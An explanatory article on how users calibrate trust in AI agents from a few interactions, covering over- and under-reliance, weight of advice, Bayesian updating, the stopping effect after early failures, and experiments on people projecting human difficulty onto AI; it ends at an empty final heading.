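# How people judge an AI agent from a few interactions, and how early failures affect whether they accept its advice

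## Trust, reliance and the user's mental model

People usually decide how far to follow an AI agent's advice after very little contact with it, such as a few questions and perhaps one wrong answer. The agent may be a chatbot, a robot or a decision aid inside other software. Psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors engineers (who study how people work with machines) have studied these decisions since the 1980s, at first with automatic controllers in industrial plants and lately with chatbots.

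Suppose a traveller asks a railway company's chat agent which Sunday trains to York carry bicycles. The agent misunderstands and gives the price of hiring a bicycle at York station. The traveller can rephrase the question or join the queue at the ticket office. She rephrases it, and the agent names the 9.14. She now has to decide whether to buy a ticket for that train.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most later work has adopted this definition. A traveller who asks an agent whether she can take her bicycle on a train is vulnerable because she may be left on the platform if the guard refuses to let it aboard. Reliance is behaviour, such as asking the agent a second time instead of queuing. Acceptance is narrower and concerns one piece of advice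 on one occasion, such as whether she buys a ticket for the 9.14. She could rely on the agent by asking again and then refuse its advice. Calibration is the match between her trust or reliance and the agent's actual performance. She trusts the agent too little if she gives up after the first reply when it gets nine in ten bicycle questions right, and too much if she buys the ticket when it is guessing.

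### Why calibration is the goal

A company that tries to maximize trust in its agent may lead people to trust it too much. Lee and See's review opens with accidents that show the danger. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust gets less attention but is also harmful. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

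Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found both errors among medical doctors. Each doctor diagnosed a series of written cases, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Each condition had only 20 doctors, and the study did not assign trust levels at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between trusting and wary doctors. The direction still matches what Lee and See's account predicts.

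Researchers call the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason count them only when the person's first answer differs from the agent's, since agreement doesn't show whether the person is following the agent. The following invented counts describe 100 such disagreements over questions with two possible answers. The agent is right in 70 of them.

| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected | Total |
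|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Advice wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects. If a user accepts 10 of an agent's 30 wrong recommendations and rejects 10 of its 70 right ones, her over-reliance is 33% and her under-reliance is 14%. The rates differ, even though the counts are equal, because the agent gives more right advice than wrong. She finishes with 80 correct answers, 60 that she took from the agent and 20 of her own that she kept when the agent was wrong. If she had accepted all the advice, she would have had 70 correct answers and an over-reliance of 100%.

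Take a second user who also accepts 70 pieces of advice but picks them blindly. He accepts 49 of the 70 right answers and 21 of the 30 wrong ones, and finishes with only 58 correct. Both users accept 70% of the advice of an agent that is right 70% of the time, and if each rated their trust at 7 out of 10, both would look well calibrated. Matching trust to accuracy on average is therefore not enough, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. For example, the traveller might come to trust the agent on timetables but doubt it on bicycles.

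### What the user believes about the agent

To tell good advice from bad, a user needs some idea of how the agent works, which psychologists call a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in their call for the workshop *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as an internal representation of a system that people build through use, shaped by their earlier knowledge and expectations. It lets them predict what the system will do. A wrong model can cause harm. For example, programmers use a file named .gitignore to list files that their version-control software should ignore. Someone who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the listed files may unknowingly send confidential data to an outside company.

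A user's mental model of an agent includes beliefs about its competence, its typical behaviour and its intentions. The reply about bicycle hire may affect all three. If the traveller concludes that the agent cannot handle questions about bicycles, she should go to the ticket office. If she concludes that it responds to one word whether or not it has understood the rest, a shorter and plainer question might work. If she suspects that the railway company built it to sell things, she should expect little from rewording the question.

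Lee and See make nearly the same division under the names performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the bases of trust between people in a widely used model of organisational trust. People also use one to infer another. They may infer a sound method from a run of good answers, or the likely method from the designer's purpose. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these bases and can be volatile when it rests on one. By that argument, trust should be fragile in the first few exchanges, when the user has seen a little of the agent's performance and almost nothing of its process or purpose, unless the user can infer those from the maker's reputation.

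The parallel with human trust has limits. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, point out that ability carries over to machines more easily than integrity and benevolence, which people may not attribute to a machine. The idea of a mental model is even less clearly defined. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers use the term interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking", and elicit mental models through methods as different as interviews, prediction tests and free drawing. Two studies of users' mental models may therefore have measured different things.

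### Where trust comes from

The traveller trusted the agent to some degree before she typed anything. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. (Their review and Lee and See's earlier one share the main title *Trust in automation*.)

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of the driving research, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as how sure the person is of their own ability, how hard the task is and, for a driver, the weather. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial learned trust, which exists before use and draws on reputation or experience with similar products, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during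 use.

In the railway case, a traveller who likes new gadgets starts with some dispositional trust. A long queue at the ticket office and a train leaving in ten minutes affect situational trust. A friend's story about the agent contributes to initial learned trust, and the reply about bicycle hire is the first thing to affect dynamic learned trust.

A person's general disposition to trust automation should matter most at the start, when they have nothing else to go on, and less as they gain experience. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general trust in automation expected the AI to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything.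 This complicates studies of first impressions, because two people who watch the same error can start with different expectations.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers most often measure trust with a rating scale. This may be a single question, such as the 0-to-10 rating that doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study gave after every case, or a questionnaire of a dozen items. Ratings are easy to collect and reflect the attitude more directly than behaviour does. However, Kohn and colleagues warn that many researchers write their own questions without validating them, and that an occasional rating reduces trust to one number even though it shifts from moment to moment. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many questionnaires also mix items about attitude with items about what the person intends to do.

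Where the advice is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. The person makes a first estimate, sees the agent's estimate and then gives a final one. The measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say the traveller guesses that her journey will take 60 minutes, the agent says 100, and she settles on 72. She has moved 12 minutes out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the agent and a weight of 1 that she adopted its figure outright. (When the advice equals the first estimate the formula divides by zero, and the trial has no value.)

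Her 0.3 is ordinary. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one, so 50% would be a sensible default, and people generally give advice too little weight.

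The average weight a person gives to advice can still mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain that someone who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and copies it on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3, the same as someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time. In their experiment, 89 participants repeatedly estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display with the help of a machine's recommendation. Most averaged the recommendation with their own estimate. Earlier studies using other tasks had found a mixture of strategies, with weights clustered at 0 (ignoring the advice), 0.5 (averaging) and 1 (copying it).

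Much advice is not numerical, so the natural way to measure reliance on it is to record what people choose. Biswas and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted the AI's output or did the work themselves. They call accepting the output delegation, and distinguish it from consultation, in which a person takes ideas from an agent but still makes the decision. For example, a programmer who accepts a suggested line of code unchanged has delegated that line.

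Two more measures of trust use money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give for the agent's help. It reflects usefulness as well as trust, because even an excellent agent is worth little to someone who already knows the answers. A bet measures belief about the agent's competence more directly. If a ticket pays £1 when the agent's next answer is correct, someone who doesn't mind the risk and would pay up to 70p for the ticket thinks the answer has about a 70% chance of being correct.

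### Why ratings and behaviour disagree

People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and use, and found that the correlation between them across people was on average quite low. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

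In Srinivasan and Thomason's data, the correlation between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. They pooled all the decisions that followed a given trust rating and correlated the averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Trust can therefore predict average behaviour well and still predict a particular person's next choice poorly.

Lee and See explain trust as one step in a chain. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. For example, someone may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that people in a simulated warehouse task used automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence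 in themselves was low. People may also use a system they doubt because they have no one else to ask. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because no teacher was available at two in the morning.

People can rate an assistant as unreliable and still often follow its advice. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Either measure alone would have been misleading, since the ratings suggest healthy scepticism and the choices suggest misplaced trust. Records of real conversations are even harder to interpret because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they show what users say next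 but reveal little about what users believe or later decide.

### From industrial controllers to conversational agents

The field began with machinery in the 1970s and 1980s, when the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Bonnie Muir, and then John Lee and Neville Moray, tested the idea in the laboratory with volunteers who ran simulated process plants and could either leave the controls to the automation or take over. Lee and See reviewed this work in 2004, by which time other researchers were testing aids that give advice but leave the action to a person. In one of these experiments, participants looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs preferred their own judgement to that of a more accurate aid. Researchers studying forecasting later coined the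 term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to drop a good algorithm after seeing it err. Hoff and Bashir published their three-layer model of trust in 2015. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, have since changed what researchers study. Plant operators watched one controller do one job for hours, whereas someone using a chatbot may ask about grammar, a rash and a train within ten minutes, and so sees only one or two examples of the chatbot's work on each.

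## What a few interactions can tell a user, and when one failure ends the learning

One or two examples of an agent's work are weak evidence of how accurate it is. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the railway company's chat agent gets 90% of timetable questions right or only 70%. If its accuracy is 90%, it has a 59% chance of answering her first five questions correctly, compared with 17% if its accuracy is 70%. Five right answers therefore favour the higher accuracy by only 3.5 to 1. A single wrong answer favours the lower accuracy by 3 to 1, because an agent that is right 70% of the time fails three times as often as one that is right 90% of the time. It takes between four and five right answers to cancel out one wrong answer.

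### Belief as a count of successes and failures

In practice the commuter has more than two figures to choose between. The Beta-Binomial model, which Biswas and colleagues used as their benchmark for how people should learn about an AI, allows any accuracy from 0 to 100%. It represents a person's prior as a record of imagined trials, with a successes and b failures. Each real success then adds one to the successes and each real failure adds one to the failures. After s successes and f failures, the accuracy she expects of the agent is:

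belief = (a + s) ÷ (a + b + s + f)

The rule is correct if the agent has one fixed accuracy, each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and she always finds out whether each answer was right.

The number of imagined trials, a + b, is the weight of the prior, or n0. Biswas and colleagues call it the prior's "stickiness". After n real answers, her belief is an average of her prior and the success rate she has seen, weighted in the ratio n0 to n. If n0 is 5, the prior and the evidence count equally after five answers.

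Say the commuter starts with 4 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure, which puts her belief in the agent at 0.80. She is right 70% of the time when she works out a journey from the printed timetable herself, so she asks the agent unless her belief in it falls below 0.70.

| What she has seen | Successes | Failures | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
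| One failure and one success | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Eight successes, then one failure | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Nine successes and one failure | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |

If the agent fails on the first question, her belief drops to 4/6, or 0.67, and she goes back to the printed timetable. If it fails after eight successes, her belief drops to 12/14, or 0.86, and she keeps using the agent. The early failure lowers her belief by 13 percentage points and the late one by only 7, because by then she has more evidence that the agent works.

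A success on the first question would have raised her belief by only 3 points. The failure changed it four times as much because she expected a success, and her reasoning is sound.

The weight of her prior matters as much as its level. Another user might also start at 0.80, but with 40 imagined successes and 10 imagined failures, perhaps after years with a similar product. One failure would lower his estimate only to 0.78. For anyone who starts at 0.80 and is right 70% of the time without the agent, a first failure ends the learning only if the prior is worth fewer than seven imagined trials.

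### The stopping effect

The order of successes and failures makes no difference to someone who sees every outcome. If the agent's accuracy is p, the probability of nine successes and one failure in a particular order is p⁹(1 − p), wherever the failure falls. The commuter should therefore end with the same estimate of the agent's accuracy, 13/15, or 0.87.

However, she sees all ten answers only if she keeps asking. If the failure comes first, her estimate falls to 0.67 and she stops asking, so it stays there. A correct second answer would have raised it to 0.71, but she never asks the second question. If the agent had answered the first question correctly and failed on the second, her estimate would also have been 0.71, and she would have asked a third.

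Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time. Of all users like the commuter, 10% will stop after the first question, and only another 4% will stop during the next nine. Those who stop will continue to believe that the agent is less accurate than they are.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. They called this the hot stove effect. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, and an AI agent may be both to a new user. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, explain that a person who wrongly believes something is bad avoids it, and so never gets the information that would correct her. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because a user who overrates an agent keeps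 using it and sees it fail.

The bias can arise even if people don't stop using the agent entirely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to people who only use an option less after it disappoints them. A commuter who now brings the agent one in five of her questions will correct her low opinion slowly, while someone whose opinion is too high asks every day and soon corrects it. At any given moment, underestimates will therefore be more common than overestimates.

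According to Denrell and March, slow learning, imprecise learning and poor memory all reduce the bias. Biswas and colleagues found that people update at about half the Bayesian rate, which would leave the commuter at 0.73 and still asking the agent. But slow learners also stay longer with an agent that really is poor.

The commuter stops partly because she looks only one question ahead. When her estimate of the agent's accuracy falls to 0.67, her beliefs still imply a 47% chance that it is more accurate than she is. Asking it once more would lower her expected accuracy on that question by about 3 points. But she also expects a two-in-three chance that the answer would be right, which would return her estimate to 0.71 and let her gain 1.4 points of expected accuracy on every later question by using the agent. She should try again if she has at least four more questions after that one.

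### When a first failure does not end the learning

The stopping effect depends on users no longer seeing the agent's answers once they stop relying on it. But a search engine that puts an AI answer above its links still shows that answer to people who scroll past it. If the commuter sees the agent answer a colleague's question correctly, that single success puts her back at 0.71.

Many laboratory experiments are designed so that participants keep learning how the AI performs even if they stop following its advice. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study saw the AI's diagnosis and the right answer in every case, whether or not they had followed the AI. Such experiments can measure how far trust falls after an error and how fast it recovers, but not how many people would have stopped using the AI before the recovery began.

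The effect also disappears when the alternative is poor. A commuter who is right only 60% of the time alone would keep asking at 0.67, and so would someone with no printed timetable. The effect requires feedback on whether the answers were right. A user who never discovers that the first answer was wrong has no reason to stop asking, although she may follow more wrong answers as a result.

### Why one failure may count for more

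The commuter applies the Beta-Binomial rule perfectly, but psychologists have several reasons to think that real users do not. Their accounts differ on whether an early or late error should do more harm.

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. The students thought the aid was reliable at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

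High expectations alone would not produce such a fall. If someone starts with 19 imagined successes and 1 imagined failure, one error lowers their estimate of the agent's accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.90. A collapse makes more sense if people think that a machine either works or is broken. For example, a user might think there is an 80% chance that the agent works and never errs, and a 20% chance that it is broken and right half the time. Her initial estimate of its accuracy is 0.90. After one error, she concludes that it is broken, and her estimate drops to 0.50.

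On this account, an error takes her belief to 0.50 whenever it occurs. The fall is larger after eight successes because her belief has by then risen to almost 1.00. But the prediction changes if she thinks a working agent might make even one error in a hundred. An error on the first trial then leaves her at 0.54, while an error after eight successes leaves her at 0.97, because she can attribute it to bad luck. This may be why the explanation helped Dzindolet's students, since it gave them a reason to believe that a working aid could fail. The explanation also raised their trust in the aid when that trust was not warranted.

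Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the idea that people expect near-perfection from machines. People who have heard that chatbots invent facts may well start with lower expectations than students had of an automated aid in 2003.

Another possibility is that bad events weigh more than good ones. Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that public trust in those who manage hazards is easier to destroy than to create. Suppose the commuter counts each failure three times. A first-trial failure then takes her to 4/8, or 0.50, and a failure after eight successes takes her to 12/16, or 0.75. If she sees all ten answers, she finishes at 13/17, or 0.76, in any order. Extra weight on failures therefore would not by itself make order matter, but it lengthens the period in which one failure can drive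 her away. She now stays only if she has seen at least six successes before the failure, whereas one was enough before.

Ordinary learning is easy to mistake for this kind of bias. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and failures changed their trust more than successes did. The commuter's belief, at 0.80, also changes more after a failure than after a success, even though the commuter gives failures no extra weight. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment has to show that failures change people's trust more than their prior expectations justify.

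Prior trust can also reduce the effect of bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) tested Slovic's asymmetry in two surveys about the nuclear power industry and the food supply. The effect of news depended on both people's initial trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad.

That persistence would be expected if people interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modeled this tendency, which they call confirmatory bias. A person starts out undecided between two hypotheses, for instance that an agent is good and that it is poor. Each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability θ (theta), greater than one half. Once she leans one way, she misreads contrary evidence as support with probability q, without realizing it. If q is 1, her first observation permanently settles what she believes.

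Smaller values of q can also trap her. When she holds the wrong view, the probability that the next piece of evidence seems to support it is:

(1 − θ) + qθ

A person with a wrong belief tends to move further from the truth if she reads more than half of new evidence as supporting it. When three-quarters of the evidence points the right way, misreading just over a third of the evidence against her belief is enough. Rabin and Schrag show that she may then become almost certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with unlimited evidence. They also calculate that if 60% of the evidence points the right way and she misreads half of the evidence against her belief, there is a 27% chance that after 50 observations she will hold a view that an observer who knew about her bias would judge to be probably wrong.

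For a user who starts undecided, confirmatory bias makes early errors more damaging than late ones. An early error turns her against the agent, and she then dismisses some of its later successes as luck. A user who already trusts the agent would be more likely to explain the first error away. The commuter, who starts at 0.80, might blame her own wording. Because the effect of an early error depends on the user's initial trust, researchers studying it need to measure that trust before the first trial.

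The model also applies only when people can misread the evidence. If the agent tells a user to take the 9.14 train and no such train exists, the error is hard to miss. Bias is more likely if the agent recommends a season ticket that may or may not save money. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, found evidence that clients of human financial advisers used unclear signals to confirm their first impression of an adviser, and that this affected how much they would pay for the advice.

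Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model can give the opposite prediction. In this model, people adjust their current opinion towards each new piece of evidence. The commuter's adjustments shrink as her evidence grows. Her first answer moves her one-sixth of the way towards 0 or 1, and her tenth moves her one-fifteenth. If she instead always moved one-sixth of the way, she would end at 0.94 when the failure came before the nine successes and at 0.80 when it came after them. The latest evidence counts most, which is called a recency effect.

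The model predicts recency when people revise their opinion after each item, and in complex tasks even when they judge only once, at the end. It allows for primacy in a single final judgment of a long series of simple items. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed that recency appears when the evidence conflicts, and that it grows as the conflicting items move further apart. Training in the task did not remove it. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, attribute a similar pattern to people giving too little weight to their prior, so that each new update discounts the oldest evidence further.

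Recency and the stopping effect can both affect the same user. If the commuter always moves her estimate one-sixth of the way toward the latest outcome, a failure on the first trial still lowers it to 0.67, and she leaves before nine successes can raise it to 0.94. A laboratory that showed her all ten answers would find that late errors do more harm, while a company that lost her after one answer would conclude that early errors do. Interpreting a test of error order therefore requires knowing whether participants could stop watching.

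### Agents whose reliability is uneven

The Beta-Binomial rule assumes that the agent is equally accurate on every question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses what happens when accuracy varies between questions. Generative AI can give an excellent answer to one prompt and a confident but wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. In one field experiment that Gans cites, AI help improved management consultants' work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

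Gans begins with a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the longer of which are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. Someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she can safely tolerate an average of 6 metres, she will wrongly decide to cross if she relies on the engineer's figure. Similarly, users may encounter an agent's weak spots more often than its average score suggests.

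In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The AI knows the correct answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The correct answer varies randomly from one task to the next, so the AI is most likely to be far out in the middle of a wide gap between known points. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X:

expected squared error = d(X − d) ÷ X

This averages X/6 over the whole gap. If there are λ known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. But a task chosen at random is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, and the gap it falls in has an average length of 2/λ. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the expected error for a gap of average length.

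A user who cannot tell where the gaps are should adopt the AI only if she can tolerate an average error of that size. If she could see the gaps, she could keep to tasks near the known points, so even an AI with a larger average error than she can tolerate would be useful to her. Better models still have this problem. Doubling the number of supports shortens the bridge's spans to 1 metre and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer ones.

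The commuter's ten answers may therefore contain much less information than the Beta-Binomial rule assumes. If they cover ten unrelated kinds of question, she has only one answer to judge each kind by, and the average across all ten may not describe any of them. Suppose the agent answers 98% of timetable questions correctly but only 40% of bicycle questions. A new user who starts with bicycles will probably see a failure and leave, even though the agent would have answered her timetable questions well.

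Gans also models how users learn where an AI can be trusted. Users in the model assume that similar tasks have similar reliability, so each answer they check tells them something about nearby tasks and little or nothing about distant ones. Even a user who tests the AI where she is least sure may need many trials. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving Gans's bound on her remaining uncertainty takes roughly four times as many checked answers if tasks differ in three respects, and sixteen times as many if they differ in nine. Gans calls this a speed limit on learning, but the theorem only gives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of trials, so users might learn faster.

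The model has its own version of the stopping effect, which Gans calls the abstention trap. Suppose the railway company releases a better agent that answers questions about bicycles perfectly. A traveller who has learned to take those questions to the ticket office will not notice, even if the new agent is at least as good as the old one at everything else. She will discover an improvement sooner if it is close to something she already uses the agent for. If it starts giving better answers about luggage, which she does ask about, she may decide to try it on bicycles again.

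## Experiments on generalising from a few successes and failures

A user of an uneven agent has to guess how well it will answer questions she has never asked it. Suppose a railway company's chat agent cannot tell a passenger when the first train to York leaves. The Beta-Binomial rule gives this failure the same weight as failing to find the cheapest route with four changes on a bank holiday. Most people would think failing to answer the simple question is much worse. If a ticket clerk didn't know the time of the first train, a passenger would reasonably doubt everything else he told her.

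Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI by assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for the AI. They call this human projection.

### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Human projection starts from what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model, in which an agent has a single level of ability and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of school tests use such models to estimate pupils' ability.

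Suppose an able agent answers 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while a weak agent answers 80% and 10%. A new user thinks their agent is equally likely to be able or weak. A weak agent fails easy questions 20 times as often as an able one (20% against 1%), but it fails hard questions only 2.25 times as often (90% against 40%). The chance that the agent is able therefore falls from 50% to 5% after a failure on an easy question, which is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.20), but only to 31% after a failure on a hard one, which is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.90).

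| What the user has seen | Chance that the agent is able | Expected success on the next hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy question | 5% | 12% |
| Failure on a hard question | 31% | 25% |
| Success on an easy question | 55% | 38% |
| Success on a hard question | 86% | 53% |

A success on an easy question barely changes her opinion, because even a weak agent usually manages it. (Dreyfuss and Raux's formal statement has the inequality for failures the wrong way round. Their predictions need the direction used here, in which easy failures separate weak agents from able ones most sharply.)

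The user's reasoning is sound if she knows which questions are easy for the agent. She usually knows only which are easy for people. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that she mixes the two:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. Say 80% of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the user will expect the AI to fail it half the time. The vaguer her idea of what is hard for an AI, the more she relies on what is hard for people, and the closer λ gets to 1.

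### Predictions about ChatGPT and about people

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. They then gave each problem once to the version of ChatGPT 3.5 available in August 2023. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

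In the main study, 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus. The average estimate was 80% for ChatGPT and 64% for a person. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, and participants overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

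The estimates for a person fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. This could mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto an AI. But Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the participants who were most optimistic about people, the estimates for a person fell almost as gently as those for ChatGPT. So some of the gap probably reflects a belief that computers are good at mathematics.

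Participants next estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one particular hard problem. They then saw whether it had solved a different problem, drawn from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, and revised their estimate. As the ability model predicts, failure on an easy problem lowered estimates more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised them more than success on an easy one. Based on the slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report, the difference was about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 for successes.

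They suggest that people may also generalise directly between problems that look alike. The problem participants were judging was always hard, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed especially relevant, which would have partly offset the extra damage from failing an easy one. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, they found a similar reaction to answers that missed the question in a way no sensible person would.

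### All-or-nothing delegation

How people react to a single revealed answer doesn't show whether they would learn better with more experience, but Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that projection can persist even after a lot of it. For example, a manager might give an AI only the hard half of the office's work. If the AI does better than her staff, she concludes that its ability is higher than theirs. In the ability model, an abler agent is better at everything, so she gives it the easy work too. If it then does badly, she looks for the one level of ability that best fits all its results. Depending on that level, she either keeps the AI for everything or drops it altogether, even when it would be best to use it for the hard work alone. Once she drops it, she has no reason to change her mind, because she sees no more of its results, as in the stopping effect.

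Their delegation study gave participants 60 problems to assign, one at a time, to a person or an AI. Half the problems were "blue" and half were "green". People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. After each choice, participants saw whether the person or AI they had picked succeeded. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. Using the AI only for the green problems would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using it for all 20 and 10.1 from using only people.

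Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box", which the instructions did not describe in human terms. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken projection. Of the 59 people in the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both colours, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

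These percentages are based on about 20 people in one group and 9 in the other. They come from a second sample, in which the researchers told participants that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level. In an earlier, larger sample without those labels, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not increase the share of best choices, apparently because many participants misjudged which colour of problem people found harder.

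The framing also lowered participants' opinion of the AI from the start, which alone could have made them less willing to use it for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for those initial beliefs, the gap in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points. By the end, participants' beliefs about the black box's performance on easy problems no longer predicted their beliefs about its performance on hard ones, while the two remained linked for Morgan. This result fits Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation better than it fits a general loss of trust.

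### Whether projection is an error

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A new user knows little about how an AI works, and treating it like a person gives her a quick first guess. A user who ignored how hard tasks are for people would have to learn how well the AI does each kind of task separately, which could take longer and delay useful adoption. Which approach works better depends on how closely the AI's difficulties match people's.

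ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its similar accuracy on easy and hard school mathematics is not evidence about current models. The experiments show how people drew inferences when human difficulty was a poor guide to a model's performance. For newer models it is sometimes a fair guide. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models, including GPT-5, on 19 combinations of a task and a language. The rank correlation between human and model performance averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty for both and 0 would mean no relation. With only 19 combinations, the figure is rough. It also concerns whole tasks, so it does not show whether people could predict a model's success on a particular question.

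*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) measured activity inside language models before they began to answer individual questions. A simple statistical model could use that activity to predict how hard people would find a question (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than it could predict the language model's own chance of success (0.40 to 0.64). What people found hard and what a model found hard also diverged further when the model did more reasoning. A user who assumes that a reasoning model struggles with the same questions as people may therefore be wrong more often than one who assumes this of a simpler model, even though the reasoning model makes fewer mistakes.

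### When easy mistakes made no clear difference

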